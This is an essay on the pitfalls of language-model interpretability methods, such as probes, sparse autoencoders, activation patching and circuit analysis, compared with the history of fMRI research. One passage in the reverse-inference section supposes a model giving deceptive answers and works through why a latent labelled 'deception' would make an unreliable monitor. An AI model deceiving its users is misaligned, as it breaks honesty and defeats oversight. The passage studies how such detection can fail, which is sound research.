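One reasonable defence of these methods is that a random network preserves real structure in the text, so a probe or autoencoder that finds this structure has made no mistake. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple computation a random network performs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise notes that the layers that failed its part-of-speech test still contain information about parts of speech. On this view, the important measure is how much the trained model improves on the random one.

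The defence is right, but it narrows what a researcher can claim. A researcher can say that the activations contain information about sentiment without comparing the model to a random network, but needs that comparison to say that the model has learned to represent sentiment. The choice of random network also matters. The geographical information in Pythia's embeddings came from training, so comparing the model to a random network that keeps those embeddings measures only what the layers add. To measure everything the model learned, the researcher has to randomise the embeddings too.

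A small gain over the random baseline can also be misleading, because if the baseline scores 0.95 out of 1, even a far better model can gain only 0.05. Two autoencoders can also get the same score when one has latents for single words and the other has latents for ideas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests testing properties that a linear probe can't recover from the tokens alone. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a probe that only detects which words are present can't determine who was bitten.

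Researchers have also looked for measures that respond more clearly to learning. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses partly trained autoencoders as the comparison, tracking SAEBench scores at 28 points during the training of each of four autoencoders. Some scores fall as training proceeds, which makes them a poor guide to what an autoencoder has learned.

A related check is stability, the chance that a latent reappears when a researcher trains the autoencoder again from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Removing latents that reappeared almost every time harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many latents that almost never reappeared.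 Stability can therefore help identify the latents that matter most to a trained model. But it can't replace a comparison with a random model, because an artefact can be stable too. In brain imaging, for example, head movement is stable from one scan to the next.

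## From correlation to mechanism

If a latent reappears in every training run and never in an untrained model, training probably created it. But a researcher still knows only that the latent is active on certain texts, not how the model uses it. Brain researchers face the same gap between correlation and influence, and they call the influence "effective connectivity".

### Functional and effective connectivity

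Effective connectivity is the influence that activity in one brain region has on activity in another. It has a direction, whereas the correlation between two regions is symmetric. Friston (2009), in *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, gives an example where direction matters. When attention changes the brain's response to something a person sees, does the influence run down from regions that direct the task, or up from regions that process the stimulus?

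Correlations alone seldom answer such questions, because holding region B fixed removes the correlation between A and C whether B is their common cause or a step between them. If A and B correlate at 0.6, B and C at 0.6, and A and C at 0.36, three arrangements of arrows would produce exactly these numbers:

- A drives B, which drives C.
- C drives B, which drives A.
- B drives both A and C.

The data rule out only the arrangement in which A and C both drive B, because A and C would then be uncorrelated.

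Dynamic causal modelling is one attempt to go beyond correlation. The researcher writes equations for how the regions drive one another and how their activity changes the blood signal, then looks for the connection strengths that best account for the scan. *The Hierarchical Organization of the Default, Dorsal Attention and Salience Networks* calls this an ill-posed problem, because several patterns of effective connectivity can produce the same functional connectivity. The researcher chooses among them using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity, so the answer depends partly on the researcher's starting assumptions.

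### Simulated brains with known links

*Network modelling methods for FMRI* (2011) tests which methods recover the true links in simulated fMRI data, which Smith and colleagues generated from networks they had designed. The data come from 28 simulations that vary the network, the scanning protocol and the flaws in the recording, and are available through the FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim*.

When the data were good, several methods detected links well, including partial correlation, its regularised versions and some methods based on Bayesian networks. Ordinary correlation also did fairly well. The direction of a link was much harder to detect. Patel's τ, which compares how often each region is active when the other one is, did best, but it was only reasonably successful.

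Methods based on time lags did very badly. The best known is Granger causality, which treats A as a cause of B if A's past helps to predict B better than B's own past does alone. In the simulations, as *The resting-state causal human connectome is characterized by hub connectivity* summarises them, several versions of it had negligible accuracy for both links and directions. The slow response of the blood may explain this. If A drives B with a delay of a twentieth of a second, but the blood vessels near A respond a second later than those near B, B's signal will rise first and the inferred direction will be wrong.

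The most striking result was that the estimated network was badly wrong when the analyst's regions did not match the true ones. A region that straddles two true regions mixes their signals, and holding that mixture fixed doesn't remove the indirect links that pass through either true region. Smith and colleagues therefore advised great caution about networks based on anatomical atlases.

Language-model researchers already know the direction of most influences, because later layers can't influence earlier ones at the same token, and later tokens can't influence earlier tokens. But they still have to choose the right units. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a network whose nodes are neurons may resemble a brain network whose regions straddle the true boundaries.

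### Reverse inference

Reverse inference means inferring a person's mental process from activity in a brain region. For example, a researcher might see activity in a region that other studies have linked to fear and conclude that the participants were afraid. Russell Poldrack examined this reasoning in a 2006 article, *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the reasoning is problematic because individual brain systems aren't specific to a single mental function.

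Bayes' theorem shows what the inference requires. If *C* is the mental process and *A* the activity, then

$$P(C\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(A\mid C)\,P(C)+P(A\mid\text{not }C)\,P(\text{not }C)}$$

Imaging studies usually estimate *P*(*A* | *C*), the probability that a brain region is active given that a mental process is occurring. Reverse inference needs *P*(*C* | *A*), the probability of the process given the activity, which also depends on how often the region is active without the process and how likely the process was to begin with. Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that cause fear and 40% of tasks that don't. Activity would then raise the probability of fear from 50% to 67%, or from 10% to 18%, depending on how likely the researcher thought fear was beforehand.

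People make the same inference when they take a latent's label to describe what a model is "thinking". A latent labelled "deception" might be active on 90% of a model's deceptive answers and 2% of its honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of 100,000 answers the latent will be active on 90 deceptive ones and 1,998 honest ones. An answer that activates it therefore has about a 4% chance of being deceptive.

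Labels have an advantage over most imaging studies because the labeller starts from passages that activate the latent and looks for what they have in common, which is the direction the inference needs. But the labeller usually sees only the passages that activate it most strongly, and deception may be much rarer in the conversations where someone later applies the label than in those passages.

Even when a latent is reliably labeled "deception", its activity may not mean that the model is deceiving anyone. The latent could respond to deception as a subject, and so become active when a user asks for a summary of *Othello*. Researchers can measure such errors much more easily in language models than in brain imaging, because they can run a model on millions of texts. Collecting enough answers that they know to be deceptive is harder.

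### A chip with nothing hidden

There is an attractive argument that language-model researchers need not worry much about the history of brain imaging. On this view, fMRI research went wrong because its signal is noisy, measures neural activity only indirectly, and comes from brains that researchers can't alter. Language-model researchers, the argument goes, won't repeat those failures because they can record a model exactly and alter it at will.

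The argument is right about some failures, such as those caused by head movement, which has no equivalent when a model runs. But it depends on the assumption that exact and complete data would have prevented the rest. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that assumption in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. The simulation gave the exact state of all 3,510 transistors and their connections at every moment while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Engineers already know how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check each result against that knowledge.

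First they disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the rest stopped one or two. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as addition, and none is specialised for a game, though a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that one was specific to *Donkey Kong*.

Next they looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to light. They found some whose activity was strongly related to brightness, but none of the five they displayed had a direct role in setting it.

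They also averaged the activity within areas of the chip, roughly as a voxel averages over many cells, and applied Granger causality. The method correctly indicated that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and for *Donkey Kong* it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

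Perfect recordings and the ability to disable any part of the chip were not enough to explain how it computes. Many of the results were true, such as which transistors a game needs, so the problem was not mainly false positives like those in the salmon study.

The study leaves open whether any method could have succeeded. Jonas and Kording deliberately used the methods naively, and they thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a whole game. Language-model researchers can often do something similar by giving a model thousands of prompts that differ only in one name. The chip was also designed by people, and a trained network may be organised quite differently.

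### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

A system encodes some information if an observer could work it out from the system's internal state. It uses the information if changing the part of the state that encodes it would change what the system does. Jonas and Kording reduced the chip's activity to six patterns, one of which closely followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. The activity encoded this signal, but knowing that did little to explain how the chip processes information.

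A probe tests only whether a model encodes a property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the common mistake as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, for example when they treat a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes a concept.

GPT-2 contains places where information can be present but useless. Each MLP in the smallest version computes 3,072 numbers, then multiplies them by a matrix that reduces them to 768 for the residual stream. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this matrix maps at least 2,304 independent directions, three quarters of the total, to zero, so they have no effect on the MLP's output. A probe trained on the 3,072 numbers could find a property perfectly encoded in those directions, even though that encoding could not affect anything later in the model.

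Researchers can intervene to test whether a model uses a property encoded in its activations. In amnesic probing, for example, they remove the property and check whether the model's behaviour changes. This is an advance on correlation, but the result can still mislead. A model may behave normally after losing a part it normally uses, and an intervention may change behaviour through a part the model doesn't normally use.

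### Later layers that compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a layer's contribution is removed. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's importance by its effect on the raw score (logit) that the model converts into a probability for its preferred answer.

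A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to that logit, with everything else unchanged. Its total effect is how much the logit falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let later layers respond. The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers.

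Later layers were making up for the loss. When the researchers removed attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 added more to the answer's logit than usual. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. This compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that directly adds ten points lowers the logit by only about three, so a researcher who looks only at the total effect will greatly underestimate what the layer does in the intact model.

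The model's weights didn't change, so the later layers were applying the same computation to an altered input, unlike a brain that relearns a skill after a stroke. Earlier researchers had seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 and suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout, and its cause remains uncertain.

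In experiments on GPT-2, removing any one of six functional networks made little difference. Those networks may do little, or other parts of the model may compensate when one is removed.

### When either of two pathways is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of redundancy. An input *X* is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output *Y* is 1 if *A* or *B* is 1. The system computes *Y* = *X* through two pathways, and either alone would be enough.

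If a researcher disables *A* by setting it to 0, *B* still carries the signal and *Y* is still correct. If the researcher disables only *B*, *A* carries the signal and *Y* is again correct. Someone who disables one unit at a time and looks only at the output could conclude that neither unit matters.

Faithfulness, the usual test of a circuit, doesn't do much better. A circuit with only *A* gives the right output when everything else is disabled, and so do a circuit with only *B* and a circuit with both. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between *A* and *B*, and no general preference for simplicity can break it, because swapping the two units doesn't change the system.

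We can tell the candidate circuits apart by setting one unit at a time and comparing the real output with each circuit's prediction. A circuit without *B* predicts that changing *B* has no effect, and likewise for *A*.

| Test | Real output | Circuit with *A* only | Circuit with *B* only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* is 1, nothing changed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X* is 0, *A* set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
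| *X* is 0, *B* set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. Setting *A* to 1 when *X* is 0 gives *A* the value it would have had on the other input, so this is a small case of activation patching.

A question is identifiable if the available evidence can single out one answer. The usual circuit test can't identify which circuit computes *Y*, even with more prompts, so researchers should report that any of the three circuits fits. Adding new kinds of intervention may rule out some of the explanations that fit perfectly, but it can't add any.

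In a real model, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidates. GPT-2's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and a backup may take effect only on some prompts.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a researcher to list every candidate explanation. In all cases, more than one explanation met the field's criteria. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it. Nobody can list every candidate for a language model, but there is no obvious reason why a larger network, with many more candidates, should have fewer that fit.

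### Patches that open an unused path

Redundancy can hide a part that matters. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the opposite error, in which patching makes an unimportant part look important. This can happen when researchers patch a single direction in an activation vector instead of the whole vector.

In a hypothetical network with three hidden units, units 1 and 3 copy the input and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so it equals the input, which reaches it only through unit 3. Unit 1 is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. Unit 2 is dormant, because changing it would change the output but it never varies.

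Now suppose a researcher runs the network once on the input 1 and once on the input 5, then patches activations from the second run into the first along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after the patch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output is exactly what the researcher would expect after patching the part that carries the input, but unit 3 hasn't changed. The patch picked up the difference between the runs from the disconnected unit and put some of it into the dormant unit, which then affected the output.

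The same thing happened in GPT-2 on sentences that name two people, repeat the name of the one who gives something away, and stop just before the recipient's name. According to earlier research, heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to find the direction in that MLP that, when patched, most reversed the name-position signal. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

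| Patch | Reduction in preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching the whole MLP helped the model only slightly, so the large effect of patching one direction within it is suspicious. Removing the disconnected part of that direction, which does nothing by itself, took away most of the effect. In a similar check, the effect of the direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Patching a direction can therefore find a real signal, and these comparisons help distinguish it from an illusory one.

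Alternatively, the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and patching one stops them cancelling. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible that such a pair exists in nearly every MLP between two communicating parts. In the three-unit network, the distinction between the two descriptions depends on the choice of axes, so calling a pathway "unused" takes some judgement about which units are real.

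The same mathematics applies to editing facts. A researcher who changes one layer's weights so that GPT-2 outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may have activated a dormant pathway in that layer, so the edit's success isn't evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

### Explanations that fit any network

Causal abstraction is a more ambitious test of mechanism. The researcher proposes an algorithm and an alignment map, which specifies how the algorithm's variables correspond to the network's activations. The researcher then patches the activations for one variable and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A high rate of correct predictions counts as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

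Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this evidence is uninformative when the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, because any network then matches any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. Intuitively, different inputs usually produce different activations, so a sufficiently powerful map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and set activations that give the required output. The map, rather than the network, is then carrying out the algorithm. Even a network with random weights would pass, just as probes and sparse autoencoders often scored well on random networks.

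Most researchers avoid this extreme by allowing only linear maps, because they assume that models represent information along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Linear maps make a false match harder, but they don't rule it out, since the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear.

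### What an intervention settles

The optimistic argument therefore fails at its last step. Altering a model lets researchers solve problems that fMRI researchers could not, such as determining the direction of an influence, but it also introduces new errors. A well-specified intervention shows how much a particular change, in a particular place and on particular inputs, alters the output, though it doesn't by itself establish whether the mechanism is located there or whether the researcher has described it correctly. Measuring that effect can still be enough to overturn a claim based on correlation.

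*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) re-examined claims about models that reason without writing out their steps. Before answering, such a model computes a few internal "thought vectors", using each one to compute the next. One such model, Coconut, was trained to find routes through a network of facts. Its developers reported that the early thought vectors held several possible routes at once and that later ones increasingly favoured the right one. They took this as a sign that the model was searching.

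Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that used fixed, learned tokens in place of the thought vectors, so feeding thoughts back in couldn't explain it. A version of Coconut trained with its lessons partly out of order showed the reverse pattern but still got 96.0% of the route problems right. The researchers then removed the thought vectors altogether.

| Model | Routes, intact | Routes, thoughts removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
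|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, lessons out of order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI, a similar model | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut can evidently find routes without its thought vectors. But another pathway might be compensating for the missing thoughts, so the researchers also ran the model on a different problem and replaced its thoughts with those from the original problem. On routes, this did nothing to restore the original answer, which is strong evidence against the claim that a search in the thought vectors produces the answer.

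They did find that amplifying certain directions in the thought vectors, by factors of up to 100, changed Coconut's route answers. They concluded that the thoughts still had some influence, and that influence is a matter of degree. But amplifying them that much probably pushes activations far outside their normal range, so it may show only that the thoughts could affect the answer, as a dormant unit could.

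For arithmetic, the interventions supported a causal role for the models' thoughts. Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% without them, though part of that fall may have occurred because running without thoughts was unusual for the model. Patching also provided evidence, since inserting all the thoughts from one problem into a run on another moved Coconut and CODI strongly towards the first problem's answer.

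Other researchers had gone further and described CODI's thoughts as a scratchpad that holds the intermediate results of a calculation. Aswal and colleagues could read some of those results from the thoughts, but they could read more from the control with fixed tokens. In every model, the match between successive thoughts and successive steps also became much weaker as the calculation went on. The thoughts affect the arithmetic, but the evidence doesn't establish that they work as an ordered scratchpad. These were small models based on GPT-2, each trained for a single task, so larger models may use their thoughts differently.

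## Analysis choices and small samples

A researcher who patches an activation has to choose what to replace it with, such as its value on another prompt or its average over many prompts, and this choice can change which circuit they find. Brain researchers make dozens of similar choices, including how much to blur the images and how to correct for head movement. Analytic flexibility is this freedom to choose among reasonable analyses of the same data. Selective reporting, or publishing only the analysis that worked, is a separate problem. Committing to one analysis in advance prevents selective reporting, but another reasonable analysis might still have given a different answer.

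### Seventy teams and one dataset

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) measured how much such choices matter. They gave 70 teams, nearly all of them experienced, the same fMRI data from 108 people who did a gambling task. The teams had up to 100 days to decide whether the data supported each of nine hypotheses, which linked activity in a specific brain region to a feature of the task. They used their usual methods, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way.

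For one hypothesis, that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex falls as possible losses grow, 84.3% of the teams answered yes. For each of three others, 5.7% did. Teams were more evenly divided on the remaining five, with 21.4% to 37.1% answering yes. Averaged across all nine hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. Researchers outside the teams, who bet on the results in a prediction market, expected an average of 69% of teams to confirm each hypothesis, but the true average was below a third.

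Before thresholding, when each map had a statistic for every voxel, the teams' maps were more alike than their answers. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had similar maps, with average correlations between 0.44 and 0.85. After thresholding, the number of active voxels ranged from zero to tens of thousands, and different teams' active voxels hardly overlapped. With a cut-off of 3.1, a voxel with a statistic of 3.0 in one analysis and 3.2 in another drops out of the first map but stays in the second.

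Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, argue that this practice makes brain imaging look less reproducible than it is. They recommend that published images fade out weaker results instead of deleting them. This would show the agreement, but different thresholds don't fully explain the different answers. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one definition of each region to all the maps, the answers varied about as much as before. When an effect lies near the threshold, modest differences between maps are enough to change the answer. Some differences also came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams' maps showed the opposite pattern to most others, and four of those teams had failed to separate the response to possible gains from the general response to the task.

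The majority was not necessarily right either. A combined analysis of all the maps supported four hypotheses, three of which most teams had rejected. But combining analyses of the same 108 people is not like combining separate studies. Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, developed methods that allow for the overlap. If *K* analyses give an average z-score of *z̄* at some voxel, and every pair of analyses has a correlation of *q*, the simplest of these methods gives

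$$z_{\text{combined}}=\frac{\bar z}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(K-1)\,q}{K}}}$$

If 55 analyses have an average z-score of 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the combined z-score is 1.4, which is not significant. The standard formula for independent studies would give 7.4.

### 768 ways to build a brain network

The gambling study tested for activity in single regions. Luppi, Gellersen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics*, examined the choices made in building a network. They combined four ways of dividing the brain into regions, three numbers of regions, two measures of association and eight rules for dropping weak links. They also varied whether links had strengths and whether the data went through global signal regression. This gave 768 pipelines, or complete sequences of steps.

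Two scans of the same healthy person should give similar networks. With the worst pipelines, the two networks differed more than five times as much as with the best. The researchers also used a test with a fairly certain answer, since general anaesthesia should change a person's brain network more than the passage of an hour does. They tested two groups of people given the anaesthetic propofol. In both groups, 85 pipelines found this effect, 455 found no significant difference, and 38 found a significant difference in the wrong direction. A researcher who used one of those 38 could have replicated a wrong result in new people.

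Only nine pipelines also met the other criteria, such as telling people apart and showing no significant relation to head movement. The number is low partly because the researchers set one criterion to admit only the most consistent fifth of the pipelines. When they admitted the most consistent half instead, 35 passed. All 38 misleading pipelines dropped links below a fixed strength. The nine best pipelines all used Pearson's correlation and kept the strengths of the links.

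### Why small studies report large effects

Even a sound pipeline gives misleading results when the sample is too small. Statistical power is the probability that a study will get a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. When power is low, a weak effect can reach significance only if chance has exaggerated it. Yarkoni made this argument about correlations of 0.4, and the exaggeration is much greater for weaker effects. The table shows what happens if the true correlation is 0.1 and the significance threshold is 0.05.

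| People | Correlation needed for significance | Power | Average significant positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 7% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 89% | 0.11 |

With 25 people, about one in ten of the significant correlations would also be negative, even though the true correlation is positive. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will see correlations of about 0.5, and anyone who uses that figure to plan a new study will again recruit too few people.

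A true correlation of 0.1 is optimistic for many studies that relate brain differences between people to their abilities or mental health. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, estimated such correlations from three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. In 3,928 children who had kept still enough in the scanner, the median correlation had a strength of 0.01, only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that held up in separate data was 0.16. With about 25 participants, the typical size of an imaging study, 99% of estimates fall within 0.52 of the true correlation, so two studies can easily reach opposite conclusions.

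In samples of fewer than 500 people, about 5% of the significant associations were significant again in a second sample of the same size. With nearly 2,000 people in each sample, 25% were. Correcting for multiple tests made replication less likely, because it selected for even more exaggerated correlations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the largest 1% of correlations, a study would need 2,200 people without correction and 9,500 with a Bonferroni correction.

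### Replies about prediction and repeated scans

Marek and colleagues mostly correlated one brain measure at a time with one trait. A model that combines thousands of connections can predict a trait better than any single connection does. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, trained such models on scans of young adults. For five of six measures, including age and general cognitive ability, samples of 75 to 500 people were enough for results that usually replicated. (BWAS stands for "brain-wide association studies".)

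Marek's group then ran the same code on the larger and more varied sample of children. *Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of 64 analyses replicated with 1,000 people in the training sample, 14% with 500 and none with 75. The adults each spent an hour in the same scanner, whereas the children were scanned for 20 minutes each, across 21 sites. So Spisak and colleagues showed that a few hundred people can be enough for strong effects in uniform, high-quality data, but not that this is typical.

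The two groups also disagreed about how to measure exaggeration. Spisak and colleagues objected that Marek and colleagues had scored models on the same data used to train them, which cross-validation avoids. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues replied that the correlations in published studies look more like scores on training data than scores on held-out data, even though cross-validation is supposed to be standard.

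Studies of other questions need far fewer people. Marek and colleagues note that 25 people are enough to map the average organisation of brain networks, and that repeated scans of one person can give a precise map of that person's brain. Researchers can also scan the same people before and after a treatment, which tends to show larger effects than comparing different people.

### What counts as the sample in a language-model study

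Repeated scans of one person don't show how people vary, and a million tokens from one network likewise support a claim only about that network. Whether a study needs more tokens or more networks depends on the claim being tested.

| Claim | What the researcher needs several of |
|---|---|
| This latent in GPT-2 responds to legal citations | Documents |
| This head in GPT-2 retrieves locations | Templates |
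| Sparse autoencoders reliably find this latent in GPT-2 | Autoencoders trained from different random starts |
| Training GPT-2 on its data produces this circuit | Copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starts |
| Language models in general have this circuit | Independently developed models |

A random start, or seed, sets the weights a network has before training. Suppose that disabling a certain head lowers accuracy by an amount that varies between retrained copies of a model with a standard deviation of *σ*<sub>M</sub>, and between prompts with a standard deviation of *σ*<sub>P</sub>. With *M* copies and *P* prompts for each, the standard error of the average effect across possible copies is

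$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_M^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{M P}}$$

If *σ*<sub>M</sub> is 10 percentage points and *σ*<sub>P</sub> is 30, testing one copy on a million prompts gives a standard error of 10 points. Testing ten copies on 100 prompts each gives 3.3 points, with a thousandth of the prompts in total. With only one copy, the researcher can't estimate *σ*<sub>M</sub>, and a standard error computed from the prompts alone would be 0.03 points rather than 10.

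Retraining a large model is expensive and often unnecessary. Millions of people may use the same trained model, so a finding about that model alone can be useful. But it is a mistake to present it as a finding about language models in general.

Separately trained networks can also have more in common than a researcher realises. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a study from about the same time that matched latents between autoencoders trained on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection used by the study had started from the same random seed, which probably explains part of the match.

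### Circuits that change with the prompts and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit depends on the sample of prompts and on the researcher's settings. They used GPT-2 and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. To imitate new samples, they bootstrapped the prompts 100 times, each time drawing at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and searching for the circuit again.

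The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share 72% of their connections, so the circuits were unstable but still had much in common. With reworded prompts, the average overlap was 0.80.

Much of the instability may come from connections that score near the cut-off for inclusion. When measured by exact patching, a single connection's effect had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average. With a fast approximation that many researchers use instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the search then keeps only the highest-scoring connections, so the remaining noise can add or remove those near the cut-off, as it can with voxels near a significance threshold. Méloux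 and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core might remain, because their measure counts weak and strong connections equally.

Changing the settings sometimes had a larger effect. The table shows four circuits from one version of Llama for the task of continuing a sentence with a later year. The numbers of shared connections were calculated from the published overlaps. "Error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

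| What replaced each activation | How scores were combined | Connections | Shared with the first circuit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts | Sum | 28 | 28 | 19% |
| Value from an altered prompt | Sum | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| Average for that position in the prompt | Sum | 33 | 14 | 41% |
| Value from an altered prompt | Median | 10 | 3 | 20% |

The choice of patch in the second row made the circuit smaller, but all 16 of its connections were in the original. Using a separate average for each position changed more than half the connections and doubled the error. The last circuit is the most troubling, because it was about as faithful as the first but shared only three connections with it. Someone who had found either one might have presented it as the mechanism.

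On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, one pair of circuits shared only one connection. This small overlap is less informative than it seems, because every circuit for that task gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and there is little reason to expect poor circuits to resemble one another.

When the researchers added random noise to GPT-2's token embeddings instead of altering the prompt, the circuits they found also changed with the amount of noise. This may not be an error, since small and large disturbances may affect different parts of a model. But a researcher who tests only one noise level can't tell whether the circuit holds at others. The study kept each trained model fixed, so it doesn't show whether a retrained GPT-2 would have the same circuits.

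### Autoencoders that learn different latents

Early results suggested that changing the random seed had little effect on sparse autoencoders. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported robust results with two different seeds. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents reappeared when the seed changed, but those studies used smaller dictionaries and an older design.

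Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents one to one and counted two matched latents as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. On a small Pythia model, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared, and on Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 were. Even when they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had convincing labels, such as one for common words in legal and formal language.

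Gerasimov and colleagues found a higher average in GPT-2, 75%, but they used a smaller dictionary and required a match only in the decoder. They also found that labels for unstable latents referred to fragments of words more than three times as often as labels for stable ones. Although the individual unstable latents seldom reappeared, the directions they covered as a group did.

For example, suppose that four latents in one autoencoder point along four perpendicular axes. Another autoencoder could cover the same space with four other perpendicular directions, each with an absolute similarity of 0.5 to each of the original four. No latent would then pass the 0.7 test, even though the two sets can represent exactly the same activations.

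More data can help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on smaller datasets with one trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict test, 2% of latents matched the larger run with 5 million tokens, and 29% matched with 50 million. They also proved that the latents converge with enough data under certain conditions, one of which is that a single dictionary fits the activations best. If several fit equally well, as in the four-dimensional example, no amount of data is guaranteed to single one out.

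### Different decompositions for different purposes

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an autoencoder's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. On this view, two different sets of latents can both be useful, just as a country can be usefully divided by climate or by language. The brain network comparison gives this view some support. Among the 35 pipelines that passed the more lenient criteria, Luppi and colleagues found every combination of region type and number of regions at least once, so very different divisions of the brain could work well.

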